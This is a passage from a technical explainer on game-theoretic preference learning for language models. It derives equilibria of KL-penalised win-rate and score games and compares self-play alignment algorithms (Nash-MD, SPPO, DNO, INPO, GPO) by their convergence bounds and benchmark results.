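The first and last terms add up to 1, and each middle term is 1/2, so the total is zero. Both divergences must therefore be zero, so the policies are identical. The same calculation rules out two different solutions of the equilibrium equation, and it also works for scores. Without the penalty, there can be many equilibria. For instance, if judges are evenly split between two responses that beat all the others, any mixture of the two is a von Neumann winner.

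The penalty also weakens the guarantee. Since no opponent can push π* below the game's value,

P(π*≻π') ≥ 1/2 + β·[KL(π*‖π_ref) − KL(π'‖π_ref)].

So π* wins at least half the time against any policy that is no further from the reference policy than π* is. A policy further away may beat it. In the cycle, with a uniform reference policy, the equilibrium of the win-rate game depends on β as follows.

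| β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.4% | 29.9% | 33.7% |
| 0.1 | 38.7% | 12.9% | 48.4% |
| 0.01 | 19.2% | 14.6% | 66.2% |
| No penalty | 16.7% | 16.7% | 66.7% |

At β = 0.1, a policy that always produces C beats the equilibrium 52.6% of the time, but its penalty outweighs this advantage.

The probability of A first rises and then falls as the penalty weakens. A heavy penalty keeps both players near the reference policy, so the equilibrium favours responses that do well against that policy. A has the highest average win rate against a uniform opponent. When the penalty is lighter, the opponent shifts far enough towards A that C becomes the better choice.

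For the same reason, the regularised equilibrium need not favour a Condorcet winner. In the earlier example with 55%, 55% and 95%, the win-rate game gives log-odds of A against B, relative to the reference policy, of (0.05 − 0.45c)/β, where c is the equilibrium probability of C. The equilibrium therefore favours A over B only if c is below one ninth, the same threshold as for a fixed opponent. Here, though, c depends on the equilibrium itself, and with a uniform reference policy it drops below one ninth only when β is less than about 0.18. With a heavier penalty, the equilibrium still favours B and keeps the ranking that reward maximisation would give. In the score game, the corresponding limit on β is about 0.82.

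### When the game reproduces RLHF

Under Bradley–Terry, the score objective has the same optimal policy as RLHF whatever the opponent does, so both players in the score game choose that policy. Ye and colleagues point out that the game splits into a separate reward-maximisation problem for each player, but they use win rates instead, "mostly for historical reasons".

The win-rate game doesn't split in this way. In the earlier example with rewards of 0, 1 and 4 and β = 1, its equilibrium probabilities are 25.8%, 29.8% and 44.4%, almost the same as against a fixed uniform opponent. Most of the difference from RLHF therefore comes from using win rates rather than from the game. As β approaches zero, all three methods end up producing only the response with the highest reward, which is also a Condorcet winner.

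Without a penalty, the agreement also depends on whether the policy can always produce the best response. When it can't, average reward and win rate can favour different policies, as shown earlier. Munos and colleagues note that a strong KL penalty can constrain the policy in roughly this way.

### Three types of people

Munos and colleagues use another example to argue that the equilibrium can represent a divided population better than reward maximisation does. The example has three types of people, each with a firm preference between one pair of options and no preference between the other pairs.

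| Type | Share of the population | Firm preference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 − ε | y₂ over y₁ |
| 2 | 1/3 + ε/2 | y₁ over y₃ |
| 3 | 1/3 + ε/2 | y₃ over y₂ |

People without a preference choose at random, so the overall win rates are

P(y₂≻y₁) = 2/3 − ε/2, P(y₁≻y₃) = 2/3 + ε/4 and P(y₃≻y₂) = 2/3 + ε/4.

For small ε, the preferences form a cycle. The win rates of y₁ against the other two sum to 1 + 3ε/4, those of y₂ to 1 − 3ε/4, and those of y₃ to 1. When ε is slightly positive, y₁ has the highest fitted reward, so a policy that maximises reward without a penalty always produces y₁. When ε is slightly negative, that policy always produces y₂ instead.

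The rule for cycles of three gives the equilibrium of the win-rate game, which produces y₁ and y₂ with probability 1/3 + ε/2 each, and y₃ with probability 1/3 − ε. These probabilities are 33.8%, 33.8% and 32.3% at ε = 0.01, and 32.8%, 32.8% and 34.3% at ε = −0.01. Munos and colleagues conclude that the equilibrium is better aligned with the diversity of preferences and less sensitive to the make-up of the population.

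The contrast is less sharp when RLHF includes its usual penalty. At ε = 0.01, the fitted rewards of y₁ and y₂ differ by only about 0.02. With a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1, RLHF produces the three responses with probabilities of 36.7%, 30.1% and 33.2%, which also change smoothly with ε. But RLHF's variety comes from the reference policy, whereas the unpenalised equilibrium would be random regardless of the reference policy.

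The unpenalised equilibrium changes smoothly here because the cycle persists, but in other cases a small change in preferences can make it jump. If A and B both beat C, and support for A over B slips from 51% to 49%, the equilibrium jumps from always choosing A to always choosing B.

The equilibrium also doesn't give each group its preferred response in proportion to the group's size. The probability of y₃ equals the share of type 1, whose members don't care about y₃. If type 1 grows to 43.3% of the population (ε = −0.1), the probability of y₂, the response they favour, falls to 28.3%, and that of y₃ rises to 43.3%. Stronger support for y₂ over y₁ makes y₁ riskier to play, and y₁ beats y₃, so y₃ becomes safer. The mixture keeps the policy from losing to any other, and it resembles the population at ε = 0 because the example is symmetric.

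### The three objectives side by side

The table gives the percentage probability of each of the three responses in the main examples. The reference policy is uniform, reward maximisation uses Bradley–Terry rewards fitted to evenly sampled pairs, and "none" is the limit as the penalty goes to zero. The responses are listed in order of reward in the Bradley–Terry example and in the order A, B, C in the others.

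| Preferences | β | Reward maximisation | Win-rate game | Score game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, rewards 0, 1 and 4 | none | 0, 0, 100 | 0, 0, 100 | 0, 0, 100 |
| Bradley–Terry, rewards 0, 1 and 4 | 1 | 1.7, 4.7, 93.6 | 25.8, 29.8, 44.4 | 1.7, 4.7, 93.6 |
| A is the Condorcet winner (55%, 55%, 95%) | none | 0, 100, 0 | 100, 0, 0 | 100, 0, 0 |
| A is the Condorcet winner (55%, 55%, 95%) | 0.1 | 1.2, 98.8, 0.0 | 53.8, 41.1, 5.1 | 87.0, 12.7, 0.3 |
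| Cycle (90%, 60%, 60%) | none | 100, 0, 0 | 16.7, 16.7, 66.7 | 13.5, 13.5, 73.0 |
| Cycle (90%, 60%, 60%) | 0.1 | 98.5, 0.0, 1.5 | 38.7, 12.9, 48.4 | 20.2, 9.3, 70.5 |

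## Which algorithms reach the equilibrium?

A preference game with three responses can be solved with algebra, but a language model can produce far too many responses to list. Algorithms for the game therefore start from an existing model and improve it over repeated rounds, usually by self-play, with the model's own responses as the opponent. In basic self-play, the average of the policies from all rounds approaches a von Neumann winner, but the current policy may keep circling it. Later algorithms bring the current policy itself to the equilibrium, but this guarantee requires exact updates, which a neural network can only approximate.

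### Self-play by multiplicative weights

Let π_t be the policy in round t. The multiplicative-weights update is

π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y)·exp(η·P(y≻π_t)) / Z_t,

where P(y≻π_t) is the win rate of y against the current policy, η is the step size, and Z_t makes the probabilities sum to 1. This is the RLHF optimum with the current policy as the reference policy, the win rate as the reward, and 1/η as the KL weight.

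Self-play can correct a mistake that results from training against a fixed opponent. In the earlier example with preferences of 55%, 55% and 95%, training against a uniform opponent favours B over the Condorcet winner A. Self-play from a uniform start with η = 10 also raises B at first, from 33% to 71%, but the same update cuts C to 4%. B's advantage came from beating C, so once C is rare, A gains on B. The probability of A is 26% after one round, then 34%, 46% and 58% after the next three, and it continues towards 100%.

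A cycle is harder. Suppose that every judge prefers paper to rock, scissors to paper, and rock to scissors. The equilibrium produces each a third of the time. Starting from 50% rock, with η = 2, the update gives these policies:

| Policy | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Win rate of the best opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 62.5% (paper) |
| 3 | 42.5% | 41.8% | 15.7% | 63.4% (paper) |
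| 5 | 21.1% | 60.7% | 18.2% | 69.8% (scissors) |
| 10 | 14.2% | 10.3% | 75.5% | 82.6% (rock) |
| 15 | 86.9% | 6.5% | 6.6% | 90.1% (paper) |
| Average of 1 to 14 | 33.3% | 28.9% | 37.8% | 54.5% (rock) |

In rock-paper-scissors, the policy keeps shifting toward the move that beats the one it currently favors, from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. After one full cycle, it is much easier to exploit than at the start, but its average over the cycle is close to the equilibrium.

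Both facts follow from one equation. Take the logarithm of the update and average it over the responses of any fixed policy π:

KL(π‖π_{t+1}) = KL(π‖π_t) + log Z_t − η·P(π≻π_t).

The equilibrium π of rock-paper-scissors ties with every policy, so the last term is η/2. Z_t is the average of exp(η·P(y≻π_t)) over the current policy's responses, whose average win rate against that policy is 1/2. An average of exponentials is never less than the exponential of the average, so log Z_t is at least η/2. The distance to the equilibrium therefore never shrinks. A smaller step size slows the outward drift but doesn't reverse it.

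For the average policy, Hoeffding's inequality provides a limit in the other direction: log Z_t is at most η/2 + η²/8. Adding up the equation over T rounds then gives

P(π≻π̄) ≤ 1/2 + KL(π‖π_1)/(ηT) + η/8,

where π̄ is the average of the T policies. The two error terms pull η in opposite directions. With K = KL(π‖π_1), the best choice is η = √(8K/T), and π then beats the average policy by at most √(K/(2T)) more than an even split. Four times as many rounds halve the error. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, state the result as a duality gap of order 1/√T.

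### Why averaging is impractical

Sampling from π̄ means picking one of the T policies at random and generating the whole response with it. Picking again at each token would give a different distribution. This requires storing all T policies, which quickly takes too much space when the models are large. Rosset and colleagues call deploying such a mixture unrealistic.

The number of rounds can also be large. A response that the starting model produces with probability p is at a KL distance of log(1/p) from that model, which can easily be 100 for a long answer. Limiting such an opponent to a 55% win rate would take 20,000 rounds according to the bound above.

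One can average the networks' weights instead, which takes little compute but doesn't average the probabilities they produce. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) gives a more principled alternative. It converts a method whose average policy converges into one whose last policy converges, by having the players use the running average as their policy. With a language model, one would still need a single network that reproduces the running average.

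### Nash-MD

Munos and colleagues designed Nash-MD so that the last policy converges. MD stands for mirror descent, a family of algorithms that includes multiplicative weights. Nash-MD solves the KL-penalised game, which has a unique equilibrium. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* identifies this as a quantal response equilibrium, a concept economists introduced in 1995 for players who favour better options but don't always choose the best.

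Each round has two steps. The algorithm first forms a geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference policy,

m_t(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ηβ)·π_ref(y)^(ηβ),

where ∝ means that the right side still has to be rescaled to sum to 1. It then makes a multiplicative-weights update that starts from the mixture and also uses it as the opponent:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ m_t(y)·exp(η·P(y≻m_t)).

Suppose ηβ = 0.1 and a response has probability 40% under the current policy and 10% under the reference policy. Before rescaling, its weight in the mixture is 0.4^0.9 × 0.1^0.1, or about 35%. The mixture pulls the policy back a little in every round, which counteracts the outward drift.

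The proof shows why it helps to use the mixture as the opponent. Let π* be the equilibrium, and let D be the amount by which π* is further from the reference policy than the mixture is, measured in KL. Forming the mixture gives

KL(π*‖m_t) ≤ (1−ηβ)·KL(π*‖π_t) + ηβ·D.

If D is positive, the last term is a cost. But by the earlier inequality for the penalised game, π* must beat the mixture by at least βD more than an even split. The multiplicative-weights step turns this advantage into progress of at least ηβD, which cancels the cost. What remains is the bound that Munos and colleagues prove:

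KL(π*‖π_{t+1}) ≤ (1−ηβ)·KL(π*‖π_t) + 2η².

With a constant step size, the bound levels off at 2η/β. Munos and colleagues therefore shrink the step over time, with η_t = 2/(β(t+2)), and obtain

KL(π*‖π_T) ≤ 8/(β²(T+1)).

The bound doesn't depend on the number of possible responses, which matters for text, but it depends heavily on β. Getting the bound down to 0.1 takes about 8,000 updates at β = 0.1 and 1.25 million at β = 0.008, the value in the experiment below. The constant is probably larger than necessary, since the Hoeffding inequality used earlier replaces 2η² with η²/8, which makes the final bound 16 times smaller.

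### Nash-MD with a neural network

These updates adjust the probability of every response separately, as if the policy were a table. For a network, Munos and colleagues replace each update with a single policy-gradient step. The current policy π writes y, the mixture writes y', and the network's parameters move in the direction

∇log π(y)·[P(y≻y') − 1/2 − β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y))].

If y beats y' by more than its KL penalty, the step makes y more likely. Subtracting 1/2 reduces noise without changing the average direction, so no value function is needed.

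The mixture also has to be approximated, because computing it for whole responses would again mean summing over all possible texts. The network version instead mixes the two models at each token by averaging their logits, with weight α on the reference model. This generally produces a different distribution over complete responses, and Munos and colleagues leave the size of the difference to future work. They also tune α separately from β, although in the theory the mixing weight depends on β and the step size.

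Their summarisation experiment, described earlier, also included mixtures and an RLHF baseline. The baseline learned from a 3-billion-parameter reward model, and the game methods learned from a preference model of the same size. On held-out comparisons, the preference model's accuracy peaked at about 78%, against 76% for the reward model. PaLM 2 Large then compared the trained models' summaries.

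| Weight α on the reference model | Wins against the RLHF baseline |
|---|---|
| 0 (pure self-play) | 48.9% |
| 0.125 | 59.8% |
| 0.25 | 51.9% |
| 0.375 | 56.1% |
| 0.5 | 50.1% |
| 0.625 | 43.6% |
| 0.75 | 28.4% |
| 1 (best response to the starting model) | 14.8% |

The model with α = 0.125 beat each of the other 13 models in the comparison. Large values of α clearly did worse. The advantage of a small mixture over pure self-play is less certain. The win rate drops by 8 points between α = 0.125 and 0.25 and then recovers, which suggests that chance accounts for differences of several points. Picking the best of several settings also makes the winner look better than it is.

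Munos and colleagues don't claim that any method is superior, and they say a fair comparison with RLHF would have to account for the quality of the reward and preference models. They also tried an opponent whose weights were a moving average of past weights. Two of the averaged models won 47.7% and 51.0% of comparisons with RLHF, so averaging weights gave no clear benefit here.

### One player and a win rate

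Traditional methods for finding an equilibrium train two policies against each other. In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) prove that training a single policy against itself is enough. Because the game is symmetric, two policies that start out identical face the same opponent and make the same updates, so they remain identical and the second is unnecessary.

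Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO) samples several attempts at a task from the current policy and uses each attempt's win rate against the others as its reward. Any reinforcement-learning algorithm can then update the policy. The average policy converges to the equilibrium as long as the algorithm has no regret, meaning its average shortfall against the best fixed policy in hindsight tends to zero. If one policy beats all the others by a clear margin, larger than any margin among the rest, the error after T iterations falls roughly as 1/T instead of 1/√T.

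Swamy and colleagues tested SPO on simulated control tasks, not on language models. In one task, a four-legged robot moves on a plane, and each final position loses to positions in the 45-degree slice just ahead of it. The robot should learn to end up in all directions equally often. Instead, the neural network showed the same circling as in the rock-paper-scissors table. The robot's final position kept moving around a circle during training, so only the average over training covered all directions.

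SPO also recovered the equilibrium almost exactly when three groups with conflicting rankings chose among three options. A reward model updated throughout training typically led the policy to a single option. But when the researchers randomly flipped some preference labels, SPO did noticeably worse than the reward model on some tasks, perhaps because a learned model averages out noise.

For control tasks, SPO can compare each attempt with a stored queue of recent ones. Language models instead need at least two fresh responses to each prompt, because responses to different prompts aren't comparable.

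### Turning the update into a regression

The methods that followed in 2024 avoid a full reinforcement-learning algorithm. In each round they sample responses from the current model, have a preference model compare them, and fit the next model to the results. The logarithm of the multiplicative-weights update is the target:

log(π_{t+1}(y)/π_t(y)) = η·P(y≻π_t) − log Z_t.

The difficulty is Z_t, which involves all possible responses.

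**SPPO**, the method of Wu and colleagues, replaces log Z_t with η/2 and minimises

E_{y∼π_t}[(log(π(y)/π_t(y)) − η·(P(y≻π_t) − 1/2))²].

This loss sets a separate target for each response. DPO and IPO only control the gap between two responses, so the preferred one can lose probability as long as the other loses more.

Replacing log Z_t with η/2 is accurate for small η, because log Z_t lies between η/2 and η/2 + η²/8. But Wu and colleagues use η = 1,000. At that value, a response that wins 60% of its comparisons has a target of 100, which would multiply its probability by exp(100). A short round of training at a low learning rate presumably moves the model only slightly towards such targets. At the start of each round, the gradient of the loss is a policy gradient with the win rate as reward and 1/2 as the baseline. In practice, SPPO is therefore closer to a policy-gradient method that refreshes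 its samples once per round than to an exact multiplicative-weights update. Wu and colleagues describe it as a "semi-online" version of policy gradient.

The SPPO paper trained Mistral-7B-Instruct for three rounds on about 20,000 prompts each. For every prompt, the model wrote five responses, PairRM compared them, and only the best and worst were used in the loss. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the win rate against GPT-4-Turbo, corrected for the judge's bias toward longer answers, rose from 17.1% to 28.5%. Repeated rounds of DPO reached 24.2% in the paper's own runs and 26.4% in a publicly released model. Starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SPPO raised the win rate from 22.9% to 38.8%. Estimating win rates from two responses instead of five made almost no difference by the third round.

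One comparison by Wu and colleagues is closer to a test of equilibrium, because it uses PairRM, the training judge, to compare the final models. A model at the equilibrium of PairRM's game would not lose to any other. But the third-round SPPO model lost to the third-round IPO model, so it had not reached that equilibrium. Wu and colleagues attribute the loss to PairRM's bias toward long answers, which IPO exploited more. That bias may also explain why SPPO did better with GPT-4 as the judge.

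A follow-up, *S-SPPO* (2026), argues that the margin SPPO uses, P(y≻π_t) − 1/2, is uncalibrated, and adjusts it according to how similar the preferred and rejected responses are in meaning.

**Direct Nash Optimization (DNO)**, by Rosset and colleagues, subtracts the target equation for one response from that for another, which cancels Z_t. Write

h(y, y') = log(π(y)/π_t(y)) − log(π(y')/π_t(y')).

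After an exact update, h(y, y')/η equals P(y≻π_t) − P(y'≻π_t). DNO applies the logistic function to both sides and minimises the cross-entropy between the results.

Rosset and colleagues prove that each exact update beats its predecessor,

P(π_{t+1}≻π_t) ≥ 1/2 + KL(π_{t+1}‖π_t)/η,

and describe this as monotonic improvement. It is a weak guarantee when preferences are cyclic. In the rock-paper-scissors run, every policy beats the one before it, although policy 15 is far easier to exploit than policy 1.

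The practical version of DNO departs further from the theory. It estimates win rates from a few samples, keeps only pairs with a large gap, and trains on them with the DPO loss, so it is close to running DPO repeatedly. GPT-4 judged the answers and also wrote some of them. The method raised the 7-billion-parameter Orca-2.5 from 7% to 33% on AlpacaEval 2.0. SPPO didn't use such a strong teacher, so the two papers' scores don't show which loss is better.

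**Iterative Nash Policy Optimization (INPO)** adds the original KL penalty. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, start from the update

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ηβ)·π_ref(y)^(ηβ)·exp(η·P(y≻π_t)).

This is Nash-MD with the current policy as the opponent instead of the mixture, so there is no mixture to sample from. They then use the idea behind IPO and replace the gap in win rates with a single vote. The loss is

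L(π) = E[(h_t(y_w, y_l) − η/2)²],

where h_t(y_w, y_l) is

log(π(y_w)/π(y_l)) − (1−ηβ)·log(π_t(y_w)/π_t(y_l)) − ηβ·log(π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l)).

If both responses are sampled from π_t, the exact update is the unique minimiser of the loss. This doesn't require estimating a win rate, so the judge only has to name the better response.

INPO's theorem shows that the last policy of pure self-play converges at a rate of 1/T in the game with the KL penalty, as long as the ratios π_t(y)/π_ref(y) stay within fixed bounds. Munos and colleagues had not expected it to converge. Exact updates keep the ratios bounded when ηβ is at most 1, because each update averages the old log-ratios with win rates divided by β. The bound is then 32/(β²(T+1)), only four times Nash-MD's. Nash-MD's mixture opponent therefore improves the constant but isn't needed for convergence.

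INPO's experiments also ran for three rounds, starting from a fine-tuned version of Llama-3-8B. AlpacaEval results are length-controlled.

| Method | Source of labels | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | none | 16.0% | 10.2% |
| Iterative DPO | reward model | 28.3% | 24.2% |
| Iterative DPO | preference model | 28.5% | 29.6% |
| SPPO | preference model | 32.8% | 29.2% |
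| INPO | reward model | 37.6% | 34.7% |
| INPO | preference model | 42.6% | 37.8% |

INPO beat iterative DPO by 14.1 points on AlpacaEval with the preference model and by 9.3 points with the reward model. A reward model's preferences can't contain cycles, so most of the gain must come from something other than handling cycles, possibly the loss or the regularisation towards two policies.

**Online IPO** is simpler still. It uses the original IPO loss, with π_ref as the reference throughout, but draws both responses from the current policy. Munos and colleagues credit Calandriello and colleagues (2024) with the observation that this approximates the equilibrium of the game with the KL penalty. The reason is that the average gradient of the loss, with the sampling policy held fixed, is proportional to

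−E_{y∼π}[(P(y≻π) − β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)))·∇log π(y)].

Gradient descent on the online IPO loss follows the same direction as the self-play policy gradient, and the equilibrium is a stationary point. The results of Munos and colleagues' self-play model, which had a 48.9% win rate against RLHF, are therefore also indirect evidence about online IPO. Calandriello and colleagues proposed a variant, IPO-MD, that samples from a mixture as Nash-MD does. GPO is a method of the same kind but uses preference scores instead of win rates.

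Three rounds are far too few for the convergence theorems to give useful guarantees for SPPO or INPO. At T = 3, the multiplicative-weights bound is informative only about opponents within a KL distance of 1.5 of the starting model. INPO's bound on the distance to the equilibrium is at least 8/β², but the starting model is already within 1/(2β) of the equilibrium, which is a tighter bound for any β below 16. The benchmark results show that a few rounds of self-play improve these models, but they don't show that the models end up near an equilibrium.

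### Looking one step ahead

Multiplicative weights circles because the policy responds to an opponent that is about to change. Several algorithms correct this by anticipating the next opponent.

The proximal-point method does so exactly. It uses the next policy as the opponent:

π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y)·exp(η·P(y≻π_{t+1})) / Z_t.

The new policy appears on both sides, so finding it means solving an equation. For any von Neumann winner π*, the earlier calculation now gives

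KL(π*‖π_{t+1}) ≤ KL(π*‖π_t) − KL(π_{t+1}‖π_t),

so the distance shrinks whenever the policy moves. An extragradient method approximates this by taking a trial step, measuring win rates against the trial policy, and then making the real update from the original position. An optimistic method avoids the extra comparisons by extrapolating from the last two rounds, with 2P(y≻π_t) − P(y≻π_{t−1}) in place of the win rate.

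The differences between the algorithms are easy to calculate near the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors. The calculations here use η = 1. Nash-MD uses β = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, so its equilibrium also plays each move with probability one third.

| Method | Opponent | Change in distance per round |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative weights | current policy | +4.1% |
| Optimistic | extrapolation from two rounds | −4.7% |
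| Extragradient | trial policy | −3.9% |
| Proximal point | next policy | −3.9% |
| Nash-MD | mixture with the reference policy | −6.3% |

Shrinking by a constant percentage per round is called linear convergence, and it eventually beats the 1/T rate proved for Nash-MD and INPO.

The proximal-point equation is also the equilibrium condition of a preference game with a KL penalty, where π_t is the reference policy and 1/η is the KL weight. An algorithm can therefore solve this penalised game, make the solution the new reference policy, and repeat. Magnetic Preference Optimization (2024) uses this method. Its last policy converges to the equilibrium of the original, unpenalised game, and convergence within each penalised game is linear. The version for language models solves each penalised game only approximately and updates the reference policy from time to time. This method reaches an equilibrium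 that Nash-MD and INPO are not designed to find, but it does not keep the reference policy fixed.

In *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Tiapkin and colleagues keep that reference policy. They prove that the last policy produced by self-play policy gradient converges with high probability to the equilibrium of the penalised game, but their analysis also suggests that the method may be unstable. To stabilise it, they place the self-play updates inside proximal-point steps, and they also prove last-iterate convergence for this combination. The practical version, Nash Prox, approximates the proximal steps with policy gradients.

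The last policy of Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO), from 2025, converges linearly to the equilibrium of the game with the KL penalty, and at a slower, polynomial rate to the equilibrium of the game without it. Its neural version takes gradient steps on a form of the online IPO loss, which avoids an inner optimisation in each round. It therefore matches its theory more closely than Nash-MD, which takes a single step in place of a full maximisation.

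Two papers apply optimistic mirror descent to language-model alignment. *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (2025) proves that the duality gap falls as 1/T, compared with 1/√T for ordinary mirror descent. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (2025) shows that the last policy of optimistic multiplicative weights, run without a KL penalty, converges linearly to the original equilibrium after an initial phase.

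That theorem requires an equilibrium in which every possible response has positive probability. Rock-paper-scissors meets this condition, but text almost never does. A von Neumann winner gives zero probability to any response outside the Smith set, so a single nonsensical answer that loses to every other response violates the condition. The proof therefore doesn't cover typical prompts, although the algorithm may still work on them.

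All these convergence results assume the win rates are available. Learning them from a limited number of comparisons is a separate problem, and self-play can make it harder because a policy that plays only itself may never sample the responses that expose its weaknesses. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) argues that training has to explore opponents as well as responses. Its method, ENPO, explores with an adversarial policy and adds a term resembling supervised fine-tuning to the loss. The paper claims that this removes an exponential dependence from the theoretical guarantee without training a separate preference model.

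## How are language models trained on preference scores, and how well does it work?

Two methods train language models on the scores of a general preference embedding model (GPM). General Preference Optimization (GPO), which Zhang and colleagues introduced with GPM, averages each response's scores against other responses and fits the policy to the averages. General Preference Reinforcement Learning (GPRL), which Umer and colleagues proposed in May 2026, keeps GPM's planes separate until just before the policy update. Both methods raise an 8B model's benchmark scores considerably. But with GPO, GPM mostly does worse than a Bradley–Terry reward once the benchmark corrects for length, and GPRL's larger gains come from several changes at once.

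### One round of GPO

GPO works in rounds, like SPPO. The current policy π_t writes K responses to each prompt, GPM computes a vector for each response, and the vectors give a score for every pair. The average score of response y_i is

ŝ(y_i) = (1/K)·Σ_j s(y_i≻y_j).

The sum includes the comparison of y_i with itself, which scores zero. With K = 5, the average is therefore a fifth smaller than it would be over the other four responses, which has the same effect as a slightly smaller step size.

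Training then minimises

L(π) = E_{y∼π_t}[(log(π(y)/π_t(y)) − η·ŝ(y))²].

At η = 1, a response with an average score of 0.5 has a target log-ratio of 0.5, which means multiplying its probability by 1.65. The fitted policy becomes π_{t+1} and generates the responses for the next round.

Zhang and colleagues write the step size η as 1/β. In their stated objective, β weights the penalty for moving away from the reference policy, but in this loss it weights the penalty for moving away from the current policy. The two policies are the same only in the first round, so after that nothing in the loss keeps the model close to the reference policy.

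GPO also works with a Bradley–Terry reward. The score of y_i over y_j is then r(y_i) − r(y_j), and ŝ(y_i) is the response's reward minus the average reward of the K responses. This version of GPO maximises reward with fresh samples each round. The rest of the training is the same, so comparing it with the GPM version shows what GPM adds.

### Where the loss comes from

With scores instead of win rates, the logarithm of the multiplicative-weights update is

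log(π_{t+1}(y)/π_t(y)) = η·s(y≻π_t) − log Z_t.

GPO fits the left side to the right side by least squares, with ŝ as the estimate of the average score. Z_t is a sum over all possible responses, so Zhang and colleagues replace log Z_t with zero. (Their printed formula for Z_t leaves the step size out of the exponent, which has no effect because they drop the term.)

They justify this by saying that late in training the policy is close to equilibrium, so the scores are close to zero. Skew-symmetry provides a better reason, which holds in every round. If both responses come from π_t, each pair is equally likely to occur in either order, so the average of s(y≻π_t) over the policy's own responses is exactly zero. It follows that log Z_t is never negative. If all scores lie between −ρ and ρ, Hoeffding's inequality also gives

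0 ≤ log Z_t ≤ η²ρ²/2.

Halving the step size halves the targets but divides this limit by four, so for small steps the dropped term hardly matters.

In the earlier example with preferences of 55%, 55% and 95%, the average scores against a uniform policy are 0.13 for A, 0.91 for B and −1.05 for C. At η = 1, the targets would multiply the three probabilities by 1.14, 2.50 and 0.35. If each probability starts at one third, the new ones would add up to 1.33, so no policy can meet all three targets. At η = 0.1, they would add up to 1.003.

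*REBEL* (Gao, Chang et al., 2024) avoids the approximation by using pairs. Like DNO, it subtracts one response's equation from another's to cancel Z_t, then fits the difference in log-ratios to the difference in rewards. If the fit is exact, the result is the multiplicative-weights update. The same method could be used to train on preference scores, with s(y≻π_t) as the reward. The drawback, as with DPO and IPO, is that the loss controls only the gap between two responses.

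### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Zhang and colleagues prove that the duality gap of GPO's average policy falls as 1/√T after T rounds. The theorem assumes that all scores lie between −ρ and ρ, that the policy fits its target exactly in every round, and that the player uses the average of all T policies instead of the last one. The step size must also shrink as 1/√T.

The published proof rescales the scores to lie between 0 and 1 and later converts them back. After the conversion, one line contains an extra ρ/2, which would allow a gap of ρ however long training continued. This term is a mistake, because the 1/2 added in rescaling cancels when the scores are converted back. Working with the original scores avoids the problem.

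As with win rates, average the logarithm of the exact update over the responses of any fixed policy π:

KL(π‖π_{t+1}) = KL(π‖π_t) + log Z_t − η·s(π≻π_t).

Replace log Z_t with its upper limit and add up the T rounds. The final KL divergence cannot be negative, so

η·Σ_t s(π≻π_t) ≤ KL(π‖π_1) + Tη²ρ²/2.

Let π̄ be the average policy and D the largest value of KL(π‖π_1) for any π. Dividing by ηT gives

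s(π≻π̄) ≤ D/(ηT) + ηρ²/2.

The right side is smallest at η = √(2D/T)/ρ, where the inequality becomes

s(π≻π̄) ≤ ρ√(2D/T).

The worst score of π̄ is minus the best score that any opponent achieves against it, so the duality gap is at most 2ρ√(2D/T).

As with SPPO, the experiments ran for only three rounds, far too few for this guarantee to mean much. They also used the last policy, estimated the average scores from a few samples, and left out the theorem's normaliser.

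### Higher win rates and longer answers

Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with SPPO and GPO, using Bradley–Terry (B–T) and GPM preference models at two sizes. GPT-4-Turbo judged the answers on AlpacaEval 2.0 against reference answers it had also written. Before this training, the model had a raw win rate of 23.3%, a length-controlled win rate of 23.1% and an average answer length of 1,959.

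| Preference model size, method | Round | Win rate, B–T | Win rate, GPM | Length-controlled, B–T | Length-controlled, GPM | Length, B–T | Length, GPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, SPPO | 1 | 31.59 | 32.48 | 31.95 | 30.87 | 1,939 | 2,066 |
| 2B, SPPO | 2 | 36.77 | 40.76 | 36.00 | 34.54 | 2,032 | 2,301 |
| 2B, SPPO | 3 | 42.12 | 45.61 | 40.01 | 36.06 | 2,136 | 2,498 |
| 2B, GPO | 1 | 33.08 | 37.95 | 34.01 | 35.27 | 1,929 | 2,102 |
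| 2B, GPO | 2 | 39.90 | 42.96 | 38.90 | 36.77 | 2,049 | 2,343 |
| 2B, GPO | 3 | 44.20 | 48.25 | 42.21 | 37.74 | 2,151 | 2,582 |
| 8B, SPPO | 1 | 27.83 | 30.85 | 32.20 | 33.48 | 1,740 | 1,861 |
| 8B, SPPO | 2 | 36.95 | 38.38 | 39.75 | 37.93 | 1,868 | 2,029 |
| 8B, SPPO | 3 | 40.92 | 41.64 | 42.55 | 39.45 | 1,948 | 2,385 |
| 8B, GPO | 1 | 30.37 | 33.19 | 36.32 | 36.00 | 1,702 | 1,850 |
| 8B, GPO | 2 | 40.11 | 42.80 | 41.79 | 40.81 | 1,933 | 2,115 |
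| 8B, GPO | 3 | 38.56 | 41.54 | 40.37 | 38.98 | 1,969 | 3,249 |

GPM has the higher raw win rate in all 12 pairings, by 2.8 points on average. It has the higher length-controlled win rate in only two, both in the first round, and trails by 1.5 points on average. Its answers are longer in every pairing and reach an average of 3,249 tokens, 66% more than the starting model's. (The paper labels the lengths as tokens. AlpacaEval itself normally counts characters, so the unit may be wrong, but this doesn't affect the comparison.)

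A length-controlled win rate estimates how often a model would win if its answers were as long as the reference answers. Every run improved on the starting model by this measure, so training on preference scores works. The table doesn't support the claim that GPM improves on Bradley–Terry as a training signal. GPM's advantage disappears when the benchmark corrects for length, and the natural explanation is that GPM-trained models win more often because the judge rates long answers higher.

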